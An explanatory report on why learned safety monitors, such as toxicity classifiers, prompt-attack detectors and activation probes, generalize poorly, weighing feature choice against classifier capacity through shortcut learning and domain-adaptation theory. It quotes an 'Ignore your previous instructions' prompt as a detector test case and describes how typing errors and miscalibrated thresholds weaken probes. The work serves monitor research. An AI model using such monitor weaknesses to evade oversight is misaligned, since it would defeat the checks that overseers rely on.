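# Feature choice versus classifier capacity in the generalization of learned safety monitors

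## What a safety monitor is made of and how its parts can be compared

A safety monitor is a trained model that scores text, or the internal activations of another model, for harm, deception, error or quality. Websites use monitors to filter comments, and AI companies use them to screen what people ask a chatbot and what it answers. In nearly all of them, some process turns the input into numbers (the features, or representation), and a classifier trained on labelled examples turns those numbers into a score. These monitors are less accurate on data unlike their training data. If the features cause the drop in accuracy, the developer should look for better ones, but if the classifier causes it, a simpler or more flexible one on the same features might be enough.

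Four kinds of monitor come up often. The best-known toxicity classifier is Perspective API, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017 and will switch off on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It takes a short text and returns a number between 0 and 1. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* reports an older test in which "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" scored 0.32 and the same sentence with "French man" scored 0.03. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out that Jigsaw normalises the scores against a dataset that is half toxic and half not. No real comment section has that balance, so a score of 0.32 does not mean that a third of readers would object. OpenAI's free moderation classifier, which is still in service, covers thirteen categories of harm and accepts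 images as well as text. In the example in OpenAI's *Moderation* guide, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence.

Prompt-attack detectors look for jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to bypass a model's safety training, and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in outside text that the model might follow. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* is a pair of small language models trained to detect both. It scores "Hello, world!" at 0.001 and a prompt that opens with "Ignore your previous instructions" at 1.000.

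An activation probe takes a language model's hidden states as input, rather than the text itself. Hidden states are the lists of numbers that the model computes for every token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe converts a prompt's hidden states at one middle layer into a single number. If that number is above a threshold, the system can intervene instead of continuing to answer. This takes very little extra computation, because Gemini computes the hidden states anyway.

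Reward models score the quality of an answer, and developers use them to train chatbots. In an example from the model card for a 2024 reward model from the developer Skywork, Jane has 12 apples, gives away 4, buys 1, and splits the rest equally with her two siblings. An answer of 3 apples each scores 13.69, and an answer of 4.5, which leaves Jane out of the split, scores −9.19. A larger Skywork model gives the same two answers 0.56 and −8.5, so scores should be compared only when they come from the same model.

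### Features, classifier and readout

Write x for the input, φ for whatever produces the features and g for the classifier. The monitor's score is then

g(φ(x)).

In a simple text classifier, φ might count how often each three-character sequence occurs in a comment, and g might be a weighted sum of the counts. In a probe, φ is the base language model run up to a chosen layer.

A developer can change φ by changing the input encoding (characters, words, word pieces), the base model, or the layer. Changing g mostly means changing its capacity, the complexity of the decision rules it can fit to fixed features. A linear classifier, which takes a weighted sum, has low capacity, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network, has more. The formula doesn't include the training data, which determine all of its fitted numbers.

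That leaves the readout. A prompt of 200 tokens produces 200 hidden states at each layer, and the probe has to end up with one score. It can use the last token only, average over all of them, or take the highest-scoring one. If x₁, …, xₙ are the hidden states of a prompt with n tokens and w is a list of learned weights, the plainest linear probe in Kramár and colleagues' study is

f(x) = (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ.

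A linear probe gives the same result whether the averaging comes before or after the classifier, because the average of weighted sums equals the weighted sum of the average. For an MLP, the average of MLP(xⱼ) over the tokens, which is how Kramár and colleagues define their MLP probe, generally differs from the MLP applied to the average hidden state. Replacing the linear classifier with an MLP and leaving the pooling unchanged could therefore mean either calculation.

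Attention pooling makes things messier. In its simplest form,

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ (v·xⱼ), where aⱼ = exp(q·xⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q·xₖ).

Training fits both v, which scores each token, and q, which determines how much each token's score counts. Replacing the averaging probe with this one changes which tokens matter, doubles the number of fitted weights, and makes the score a nonlinear function of the hidden states. Kramár and colleagues' version also passes every hidden state through an MLP first and sums several such heads. Their MultiMax probe uses the same kind of MLP but takes the highest-scoring token for each head, so comparing attention with MultiMax comes much closer to testing readout alone.

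If a developer freezes the base model and trains only g, training does not change φ. Fine-tuning, however, usually updates the base model's weights, so training on the labels changes φ too, and the boundary between features and classifier becomes unclear. A comparison between a fine-tuned detector and a probe on a frozen model therefore varies both the representation and the amount of fitting. Meta recommends fine-tuning Prompt Guard further on an application's own data, which would change φ again.

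This report therefore treats readout as a separate choice from representation and capacity. If a probe recovers when it pools over more tokens, that is evidence that readout matters, but it does not help decide between better features and a more complex classifier. If the new pooling also adds fitted weights, attributing the recovery to readout requires a control that adds the same capacity at the old token position.

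### Kinds of test

The easiest test is a random split, in which the developer shuffles the data, holds some rows back and tests the monitor on those. Cross-validation repeats this until every row has been in the test set. Both tests are in-distribution, meaning the test rows come from the same sources as the training rows, so the result can greatly overstate how well the monitor works on data from other sources.

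*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) reports that a classifier built on DeBERTa-v3, a small language model, reached 100% accuracy on a random split but 75.5% with the same training settings and three attack types withheld from training. The prompts came from shared templates, and 70.1% of the held-out rows in the random split had the same first 50 characters as some training row. The classifier could therefore have scored well on the random split by recognising templates. That would be a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the data the monitor will be used on.

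In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) proposed leave-one-dataset-out testing, a stricter procedure for evaluating prompt-attack classifiers. The developer trains on every dataset but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. The classifier cannot benefit from the quirks of a dataset it was not trained on, and scores are usually well below those from cross-validation. However, some datasets contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, so many of the usual metrics cannot be computed on them.

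A change of task is harsher still. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, studied probes that predict whether a language model's output is correct, and set up five conditions for each test dataset:

- training data from the same dataset
- a mix of other datasets, some from the same task and some not
- one other dataset from the same task
- several datasets from a different task, such as summarisation when the test is question answering
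- one dataset from a different task

The amount of training data was held constant, so a drop in performance can't be attributed to fewer examples. Some design choices, including feature type and pooling, made little difference in-distribution but a large difference out-of-distribution. A random split is therefore close to useless for choosing between designs. "Out-of-distribution" is also a matter of degree, since a monitor that works on an unseen dataset may still fail on an unseen task.

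### Two metrics that can disagree

Most monitors give each input a score, and the operator sets a threshold above which inputs are flagged. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless inputs that are flagged, and the true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful inputs that are flagged.

AUROC doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful example scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. It also equals the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR over all thresholds. TPR at 1% FPR is the share of harmful cases caught when the threshold flags 1% of harmless ones. Operators care about performance at low FPRs because most traffic is harmless. With a million harmless prompts a day, even a 1% FPR means 10,000 false alarms.

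AUROC can be high even when a detector performs badly at low FPR, because it measures the area under the whole curve. The stretch between 0% and 1% FPR is a hundredth of the curve's width, so it can add at most 0.01 to the area. A detector that caught nothing in that stretch and everything beyond it would have an AUROC of 0.99, but would be useless to an operator who can tolerate only 1% false alarms.

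Real detectors come close to this. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) tested a linear probe for malicious prompts after adding about three ordinary typing errors to each test message. AUROC fell by about half a point on a 100-point scale, while TPR at 1% FPR fell by 12 points. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested jailbreak detectors on twelve families of attack. The detectors included a linear probe and MTK, which compares a prompt's hidden states, layer by layer, with those of 1,600 reference prompts.

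| Detector | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, clean prompts (David and colleagues) | 0.998 | 97.4% | 99.5% |
| Same probe, prompts with typing errors | 0.993 | 85.4% | 96.7% |
| MTK on Llama-3, mean of twelve attack families (Tehabsim and colleagues) | 0.962 | 17.4% | 74.2% |
| Linear probe on Llama-3, same attacks | 0.938 | 41.6% | 68.3% |

The bottom two rows matter most for comparing designs. MTK has a higher AUROC than the linear probe and catches more attacks at 5% FPR, but the linear probe catches more than twice as many at 1% FPR, so the better design depends on the metric.

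The strict metric can change sharply with a small shift in the threshold. On Llama-2, MTK caught 11.4% of one attack family at an FPR of 5.4% and all of it at 7.6%, because those attacks had nearly identical scores just under the threshold. The metric also requires many harmless test examples. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) omits it for any test set with fewer than 100 harmless examples, since a single false alarm would put the FPR above 1%. A threshold set on one dataset may also give a different FPR on another. When Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions, MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the base model. A TPR measured with a threshold fitted to the test data is therefore likely to overstate performance in deployment.

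### A crossed comparison with invented numbers

Suppose a team wants to know whether its monitor fails on new data because of the features or the classifier. It tries two representations, character n-gram counts (counts of short character sequences) and hidden states from a language model. It pairs each with a linear classifier and with an MLP, trains all four combinations on the same data, and keeps the readout fixed. Every figure in this table is invented.

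| Representation | Classifier | AUROC in-distribution | AUROC out-of-distribution | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n-grams | linear | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| n-grams | MLP | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| hidden states | linear | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| hidden states | MLP | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.15 |

In the out-of-distribution column, hidden states score 0.12 higher than n-grams with a linear classifier and 0.18 higher with an MLP. The average, 0.15, is the effect of representation. Switching from the linear classifier to the MLP lowers the score by 0.04 on n-grams and raises it by 0.02 on hidden states, so the average effect of capacity is −0.01. The interaction is the difference between those two capacity effects, 0.02 − (−0.04) = 0.06, and it measures how much the effect of one choice depends on the other. It matters here because the average effect of capacity is close to zero even though the MLP hurts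 on n-grams and helps a little on hidden states.

In-distribution, the same sums give 0.02 for representation and 0.02 for capacity, so a team with only a random split would conclude that the two matter equally. The drop column measures generalization most directly. Better features shrink the drop by 0.13 on average, and the MLP widens it by 0.03.

Suppose the team had run only two of the four combinations, the old monitor (n-grams, linear) and a new one (hidden states, MLP). Out-of-distribution AUROC rises from 0.70 to 0.84, and in the table most of that gain comes from the features. But the team would see the same two scores if n-grams with an MLP also scored 0.84 and hidden states with a linear classifier scored 0.70, in which case all of the gain would come from capacity. More test data for those two monitors would not distinguish the two cases. To do that, the team has to train at least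 one of the missing combinations, and it needs both to measure the interaction.

Small differences call for caution even when all four cells are filled. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained from different random starting points varied a good deal, especially the non-linear ones. If each cell has an independent standard error of s, an average effect also has a standard error of s, but the interaction has a standard error of 2s, which makes it harder to establish.

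Whether feature choice or classifier capacity matters more also depends on how much the options for each differ. Character counts differ much more from the hidden states of a large language model than a linear classifier does from a small MLP, so a study comparing these options could find that feature choice matters more. A study that tested a linear classifier and a very large network on each of two neighbouring layers could easily find that capacity matters more, and both results could be right for the options compared.

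## Why classifiers learn shortcuts: simplicity bias and its limits

A crossed comparison can show that better features or a larger classifier helped a monitor on new data, but not why. The usual explanation for a drop in performance on new data is that the classifier learned a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) distinguishes shortcuts from ordinary overfitting. A shortcut still works on new examples from the training sources, where an overfitted rule fails, but it fails on data from other sources.

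"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives a toy example in which a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance when the objects moved. It had learned position rather than shape, and both fit the training data. A convolutional network would not have learned this shortcut, because it applies the same filters everywhere in the image. The pictures and labels would be the same, so the difference would come from what each network can extract from its input.

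A real example is a pneumonia classifier that worked well on chest X-rays from the hospitals in its training data and much worse on X-rays from other hospitals. It had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, for example from a metal token in the scan. The hospital predicted pneumonia fairly well because some hospitals had more cases than others. A prompt-attack detector could similarly learn to recognise which dataset a prompt came from.

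Collecting more data of the same kind rarely removes shortcut features. Training settles on them even when better features are present, and the leading explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to rely on the simplest predictive features and neglect others.

### Networks that use only the simplest feature

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which they controlled how simple each feature was. Their simplest feature is a number, positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single threshold separates the classes. In a "5-slab" feature, the two classes alternate in five bands along a line, so a classifier needs four thresholds. Each feature predicts the label perfectly.

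The main dataset had 50 features, of which one was linear and the other 49 were 5-slabs. To find out which a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled a feature's values across the test examples, which breaks its link to the label. Shuffling the linear feature cut the area under the precision-recall curve to 0.5, which is chance here, while shuffling all 49 5-slabs together left it at 1.0. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all behaved this way, and so did a network 2,000 units wide on a dataset with 249 complex features and one simple one.

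The networks had enough capacity and data to learn the slab features. When Shah and colleagues removed the linear feature, the same networks reached 100% accuracy on the same number of examples. The networks also relied on the simplest feature when none was linear. In a dataset with one 5-slab feature and many 7-slab features, they used only the 5-slab feature.

In a version with images, each input was a handwritten digit stacked on top of a photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks relied on the digit alone, even though one of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when it had to tell cars from trucks without the digit.

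The most worrying result comes from a dataset in which the simple feature could predict the label only 95% of the time, while each 7-slab could predict it perfectly. Six networks of different widths and depths scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on test data, and about 50% once the simple feature was shuffled. Their training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, which is higher than the simple feature alone allows. The networks had probably used their spare capacity to memorise many of the exceptions, which raised their training accuracy but not their test accuracy.

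These datasets are artificial. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that researchers use semi-synthetic data for such demonstrations because "feature" has no general definition, and features are easier to define in such data. The effect looks milder on natural images. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained three kinds of network on data in which several cues predicted the label equally well. On drawings of simple shapes, all three relied on colour almost completely. On photographs of faces, no cue dominated to that degree, though all three relied on ethnicity more than on gender or age. When Scimeca and colleagues removed colour from the shapes task, the networks switched to size. Removing one known shortcut from a monitor's training data may likewise lead the monitor to rely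 on another.

### Predictivity and availability

"Simple" is hard to measure outside toy data, so Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, split the problem in two. A feature's predictivity is how often it gives the right label in the training data. Its availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They generated data from a core feature z_c and a shortcut feature z_s, and hid both in a 100-dimensional input:

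x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c.

Here w_s and w_c are random directions, and α_s and α_c are scales. Raising α_s makes the shortcut more available without changing how well it predicts the label. In other experiments, passing a feature through random nonlinear layers first made it less available.

Hermann and colleagues measured shortcut bias as a trained model's reliance on the shortcut minus the reliance of the statistically optimal classifier. When the shortcut and the other feature were each right 90% of the time, networks relied more on the one with the larger scale. With a large enough difference in scale, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive. For a shortcut that was right 85% of the time and had 64 times the scale of the other feature, the bias grew with the number of layers. Linear models showed little bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units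 was enough to produce it.

They also proved a version of this for very wide two-layer networks. With a for availability and μ for a quantity that rises with predictivity, a network with ReLU units (the most common nonlinearity) is more sensitive to the shortcut whenever

a_s μ_s > a_c μ_c.

A feature that is right 90% of the time has μ ≈ 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has μ ≈ 1.04. The network is therefore more sensitive to the less accurate feature once that feature is about 1.24 times as available. In a linear network, the two sensitivities are equal whatever the scales. The proof depends on several approximations and gives only the direction of the effect. The difference between the features first appears in a ninth derivative, so the theorem is not evidence that the effect is large.

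The image experiments matter more for the choice between features and classifier. Hermann and colleagues trained an 18-layer network to classify birds in photographs where the background also predicted the type of bird. On birds with mismatched backgrounds, accuracy fell much further than it would for an optimal classifier. With the same kind of network, accuracy rose again when they changed only the input, by making the bird larger, deleting patches of background or removing the background's colour.

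### Linear classifiers are not immune

It would be easy to conclude that a linear probe is safe from shortcuts. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, show that it isn't. NTK stands for neural tangent kernel, which describes how much a training step on one example changes a network's output on another. For very wide networks the kernel stays fixed during training, and mathematicians can split it into independent patterns called eigenfunctions. Each has an eigenvalue λ that sets how fast the network learns it. After training time t at learning rate η, the remaining error along a pattern is its starting error times

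e^(−ηλt).

In a linear network, doubling a pattern's eigenvalue λ halves the time needed to reach a given error on that pattern. Lim and colleagues proved that when most training examples share a shortcut, the patterns with the largest eigenvalues align with that shortcut, so the network learns it first.

The shortcut also keeps more influence after training has finished. Suppose the training examples form clusters in unrelated directions, with equal spread σ² and centres at distance 1 from the origin. A cluster that holds a share π of the examples ends up with a weight of

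π / (σ² + π).

With σ² = 0.5, a cluster that follows the shortcut and holds 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.47, while a cluster that contradicts the shortcut and holds 5% gets 0.09. With very tight clusters (σ² = 0.01), the weights are 0.98 and 0.83. Rare counterexamples therefore have the least influence when the data are noisy, as text from real users usually is.

This is compatible with Hermann and colleagues' finding that linear models are nearly unbiased, because they measure bias relative to the best classifier for the training distribution, which also uses the shortcut as far as the training data justify it. A linear probe can have no shortcut bias in this sense and still fail when the shortcut stops working. It avoids only the extra reliance that comes from availability. That protection weakens if the developer penalises large weights, as is common, because a feature with a large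 scale needs only a small weight.

Lim and colleagues proved their results for linear networks and idealised clusters. They also tested an 18-layer image network on photographs of birds and faces, where the shortcut labels again lined up better with the top patterns than the true labels did.

### How gradient descent reaches the shortcut first

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved what happens in a small nonlinear network during ordinary training (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the standard method). Each input is a list of d values, all +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two, so it is positive when they differ:

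y = −x₁x₂.

The third value, x₃, is a shortcut that matches the label in all but a fraction λ of examples (this λ is unrelated to the eigenvalues above).

Neither x₁ nor x₂ alone carries information about the label, but their combination does. The shortcut correlates with the label directly, so the first training steps push the network towards it. The weights for the XOR rule also grow, but they start with a disadvantage of roughly √d. By the time they noticeably affect the output, the network already uses the shortcut to classify most examples correctly and confidently. Those examples then produce almost no error signal, so the XOR weights nearly stop growing.

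At the end of training, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut holds and 0% on examples where it fails. By then, the network has seen about as much data as it would have needed to learn XOR without the shortcut.

The proof requires a nearly perfect shortcut, with λ shrinking towards zero as d grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar also ran simulations with 100 dimensions, in which the shortcut dominated at λ = 0.1. With more counterexamples and the same network size, some neurons learned the XOR rule later in training, while others kept the shortcut.

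In the same model, no linear classifier can represent the true rule using the original features, but a better representation would make this possible. Suppose the features included the product −x₁x₂ as a separate number. Its correlation with the label would be 1, while the shortcut's would be 0.8 with λ = 0.1. A linear classifier would then learn the true rule faster than the shortcut and, with long enough training, would rely almost entirely on the true rule.

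### Why more capacity is a doubtful remedy

Together these results explain why a larger classifier may not help on new data. Capacity is sometimes the obstacle, as it is for a linear classifier on XOR, but Shah and colleagues' networks could already represent the complex rule and learned it easily once the simple feature was gone. Gradient descent first learns the feature that correlates most directly with the label. Once that feature explains most of the training data, little error remains to drive learning of other features. A larger classifier can then memorise the remaining exceptions, after which learning the true rule would no longer reduce the training error.

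Hermann and colleagues found that adding depth can make shortcut learning worse. Adding width seems to have little effect. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2024) proves that if the starting weights are small, the neurons that matter line up along a few directions early in training. The data determine these directions, and adding neurons does not change them.

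Parameter count is also a poor guide to how well a model learns complex features. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared MLPs with transformers on parity tasks, where the label depends on whether a hidden subset of bits contains an odd number of ones. The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters. They handled noisy labels better but struggled with long parities even when data were plentiful, while the MLPs kept improving with more data. Paren used different learning rates and regularisation for the two, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, but it shows that a much larger model can be worse at learning a complex feature.

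### Counting the cost of a rule in bits

None of this says how much data it would take to move a classifier off a shortcut. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to estimate it. They treat learning as compression. To send someone the labels of a dataset, one can first send a rule and then send corrections wherever the rule is uncertain or wrong. The total cost in bits is

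L(p) + Σ −log₂ p(y|x),

where L(p) is the length of the rule and the sum is the cost of the labels given the rule. Their hypothesis is that a network behaves as if it picked the rule with the lowest total. The length of the rule is a one-off cost, and the corrections grow with the number of examples, so the cheapest rule changes as data accumulate.

Take a shortcut that costs 10 bits to describe and is right 95% of the time, and a true rule that costs 1,000 bits and is always right. The shortcut's errors cost

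−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.286 bits per example.

With 1,000 examples, the shortcut takes 10 + 286 = 296 bits in total, far fewer than the true rule's 1,000. With 10,000 examples, it takes about 2,874 bits, so the true rule needs fewer bits. The two are equal at 990 / 0.286, or roughly 3,460 examples. The next table keeps the shortcut itself at 10 bits and changes one or the other of the remaining assumptions.

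| Accuracy of the shortcut | Length of the true rule | Examples before the true rule is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1,000 bits | about 3,460 |
| 99% | 1,000 bits | about 12,250 |
| 75% | 1,000 bits | about 1,220 |
| 95% | 100 bits | about 310 |
| 100% | 1,000 bits | never |

If the shortcut has no exceptions in the training data, more of the same data will never make the true rule take fewer bits than the shortcut. The 100-bit row shows what a better representation might do. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining works this way, because a pretrained model already contains much of what the true rule needs, so the rule takes fewer bits to specify. Classifier capacity is not in the formula and affects the outcome only by allowing or excluding a rule, or by changing how many bits the rule takes.

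To test the theory, Marty and colleagues used images of handwritten digits in which colour served as a shortcut. Across their configurations, the predicted and actual dataset sizes at which networks switched from one feature to another had a correlation of 0.976. However, they estimated each rule's length from how quickly a network learned that feature on its own. The theory therefore predicts how features compete from how easy each is to learn separately, but does not explain why one is easier. Real networks also moved between features gradually, while the theory predicts an abrupt switch.

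### When simplicity helps

Simplicity bias can also be useful. Large networks can fit even random labels, so they could memorise any training set and learn nothing general. In practice they usually do well on new data from the same sources, and one of the main explanations is that they favour simple rules.

Simplicity bias can even protect against a shortcut when the shortcut is the more complicated rule. Marty and colleagues added watermarks to their digit images, using patterns that a network would have to memorise one by one. With a moderate amount of data, networks relied on the intended feature, the shape of the digit. With more data, the benefit of memorising the watermarks outweighed the added complexity, and the networks relied less on shape, which made them less robust.

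Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, looked for tasks where a preference for simple rules does harm. They replaced the ReLU in ordinary networks with activation functions optimised separately for each task, and measured the complexity of the resulting classifiers. This barely helped on standard image classification, where one of the optimised functions closely resembled those already in common use. The gains were large on other tasks. On 16 tabular datasets, ordinary MLPs generally did worse than decision trees, and the new functions closed the gap. On 22 arithmetic-like tasks, a single shared function raised average accuracy from 19.9% to 61.5%. The improved classifiers were usually more complex, although simple ones still did better on some of the tabular datasets.

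Teney and colleagues also returned to images that combine digits with photographs. An ordinary ReLU network used only the digits, so its accuracy was at chance (10%) when only the photograph was informative. With a different activation function, the same network relied more on the photographs, which shows that simplicity bias is not an unavoidable result of gradient descent. But they needed validation images with uninformative digits to find that function, and with enough training the network went back to relying mainly on the digits. A monitor's developer who had such examples could also add them to the training data.

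These findings weaken any general rule that simple classifiers generalize better. But they give little support to the idea that more capacity is the solution, because Teney and colleagues changed the kind of function the network learns easily, not the network's size. They cite earlier work showing that width changes a network's capacity but not its bias toward simple rules.

### What the theories predict for monitors

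Most of this theory concerns networks that learn features from scratch, often on artificial data. A fine-tuned detector is fairly similar to these networks, but a probe on a frozen language model is not, because it can only use features the model already computes. The predictions below are therefore extrapolations, but they can be tested.

Replacing a linear classifier with an MLP on the same features should raise scores on a random split more reliably than scores on new datasets. Where the features contain an easy shortcut, the MLP may do worse on new data. The MLP should help when the property of interest depends on a combination of features, as in XOR, and the training data contain enough cases where the shortcut fails. The effect of capacity should therefore vary across representations, and a crossed comparison measures this interaction.

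A new representation should help when it makes harmful intent easier to extract than the shortcut. The hidden states of a capable language model are likely to do this better than character counts, but they may also encode a prompt's topic, writing style or source very clearly, and a probe could rely on those instead.

Changing the training data could matter more than the choice of features or classifier capacity. In the bit-counting example, adding counterexamples that cut the shortcut's accuracy from 95% to 75% reduced the data needed to learn the true rule by almost two thirds. Adding a thousand examples that all fit the shortcut would bring the classifier no closer to that rule.

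The readout should also affect which features a classifier learns, because pooling changes how available each feature is. Hermann and colleagues found that image networks rely more on objects that cover more of the picture, and averaging over tokens could have a similar effect. In a 200-token prompt, averaging shrinks a signal present at only one token to 1/200 of its size, while a writing style present at every token keeps its full strength. An averaging probe should therefore be more likely to learn shortcuts based on style than a probe that takes the highest-scoring token.

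The claim that feature choice matters more than classifier capacity would be doubtful if replacing linear classifiers with MLPs, while keeping the same features, readout and training data, regularly recovered most of the accuracy lost on new datasets.

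## Whether the fault lies in the features or in the classifier on top

A monitor that fails on new data may lack the information it needs, or it may have the information and give it too little weight. The standard theory here comes from domain adaptation, the study of classifiers trained on one kind of data and used on another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, use the example of a spam filter trained on the email of existing users (the source) and then given to a new user (the target). Let H be the set of classifiers that the training method can choose from. For any classifier h in H, and leaving out a correction for finite samples, they proved that

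ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

Here ε_S and ε_T are the error rates on source and target. The divergence d measures how much the two domains differ for the classifiers in H. It is twice the largest gap, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the pair disagrees on source and how often it disagrees on target. λ is the lowest sum of source and target error that a single classifier in H can reach (it is unrelated to the λs of the previous section).

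The proof compares h with the best joint classifier, h*. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on the target. That rate is at most ½d higher than their disagreement rate on the source. Their disagreement rate on the source is at most the sum of their source errors. Adding these up gives the bound. With a source error of 2%, a ½d of 10 points and a λ of 3%, the target error is at most 15%, and could be much lower.

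### What features and capacity do to the bound

The representation affects all three terms, because every error rate and every disagreement depends on the features. Capacity also affects all three. A larger H can only lower λ and the best achievable source error, but it can only raise the divergence, because there are more pairs of classifiers to compare. The finite-sample correction also grows. So the bound gives no general reason to expect a more complex classifier to do better or worse on new data.

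In an earlier paper, *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues ran a small experiment that varied only the representation. They trained linear classifiers to label parts of speech in the Wall Street Journal and tested them on biomedical abstracts. To estimate the distance between the domains, they trained another linear classifier to tell newspaper text from biomedical text. This distance runs from 0, when the classifier can do no better than guess, to 2, when it separates the domains perfectly.

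| Representation | Training loss | Distance between domains | Error on biomedical text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million original features | 0.003 | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| Random projection to 200 numbers | 0.254 | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence learning, 200 numbers | 0.070 | 0.211 | 21.6% |

Structural correspondence learning describes each word feature by how often it occurs with features that are common in both domains. It brought the domains about as close together as the random projection did but kept the information needed for the task.

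### Why aligned features can still fail

A representation that makes the domains look alike and allows a low source error is not necessarily a good one. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which each input is a single number. Source inputs lie between −1 and 0 and are positive above −½. Target inputs lie between 1 and 2 and are positive below 1½. A classifier that answers "positive" between −½ and 1½ is always right in both domains, so λ is 0.

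A representation that adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input spreads both domains evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, so their distributions become identical. But the source positives are in the upper half and the target positives are in the lower half. Any answer a classifier gives at a point is wrong in exactly one domain, so its two error rates add up to 1, and a classifier with no source errors gets every target input wrong.

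The unaligned version also shows that extra capacity can make a good rule available but does not make training produce it. If H contains only single thresholds, λ is ½, because a threshold that is perfect in one domain misclassifies half of the other. Allowing two thresholds reduces λ to 0. However, a single threshold at −½ fits the source data just as well, and nothing in those data would lead a learner to add another at 1½.

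Aligning features can also force errors when the positive class is more common in one domain than in the other. Suppose half of a monitor's training prompts are harmful but only 1% of real traffic is. If the features have exactly the same distribution in both, any classifier flags the same share of prompts in both, so its error rates on training prompts and real traffic add up to at least 49%. Zhao and colleagues proved a general lower bound that also covers partial alignment, though it is looser (about 14% in this example). In their experiments on handwritten and street-sign-style digits, a method that trains features to be indistinguishable across domains raised target accuracy within the first ten iterations, but target accuracy then gradually fell while source accuracy kept rising.

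### Refitting only the last layer

If a network relies on a shortcut, its features may still contain the true signal. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this on Waterbirds, a set of images made by pasting cut-out photographs of birds onto backgrounds. In 95% of the training images, landbirds appear on land and waterbirds on water. Only 56 of about 4,800 images show a waterbird on land. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, which is the classifier's accuracy on the combination of bird and background where it does worst.

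An ordinary 50-layer network had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds. A network trained without any mismatched backgrounds improved from 38.4% to 94%. These networks could recognise the birds well, but the background outweighed the bird in the final decision.

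The remedy is to replace the trained network's last layer with a new linear classifier, fitted on the network's features using a small held-out set in which every group is the same size. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted the classifier ten times on different balanced subsets and averaged the weights. They also applied the method to CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the shortcut is gender, and to MultiNLI, where the task is to classify how two sentences relate and words like "never" are a shortcut for "contradiction".

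| Dataset | Worst group, original | Worst group, refitted | Mean, original | Mean, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |

Mean accuracy fell on every dataset because the mean weights each group by its share of the training data, where the shortcut is useful. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a similar trade-off for regression, where relying on a shortcut can improve in-distribution performance.

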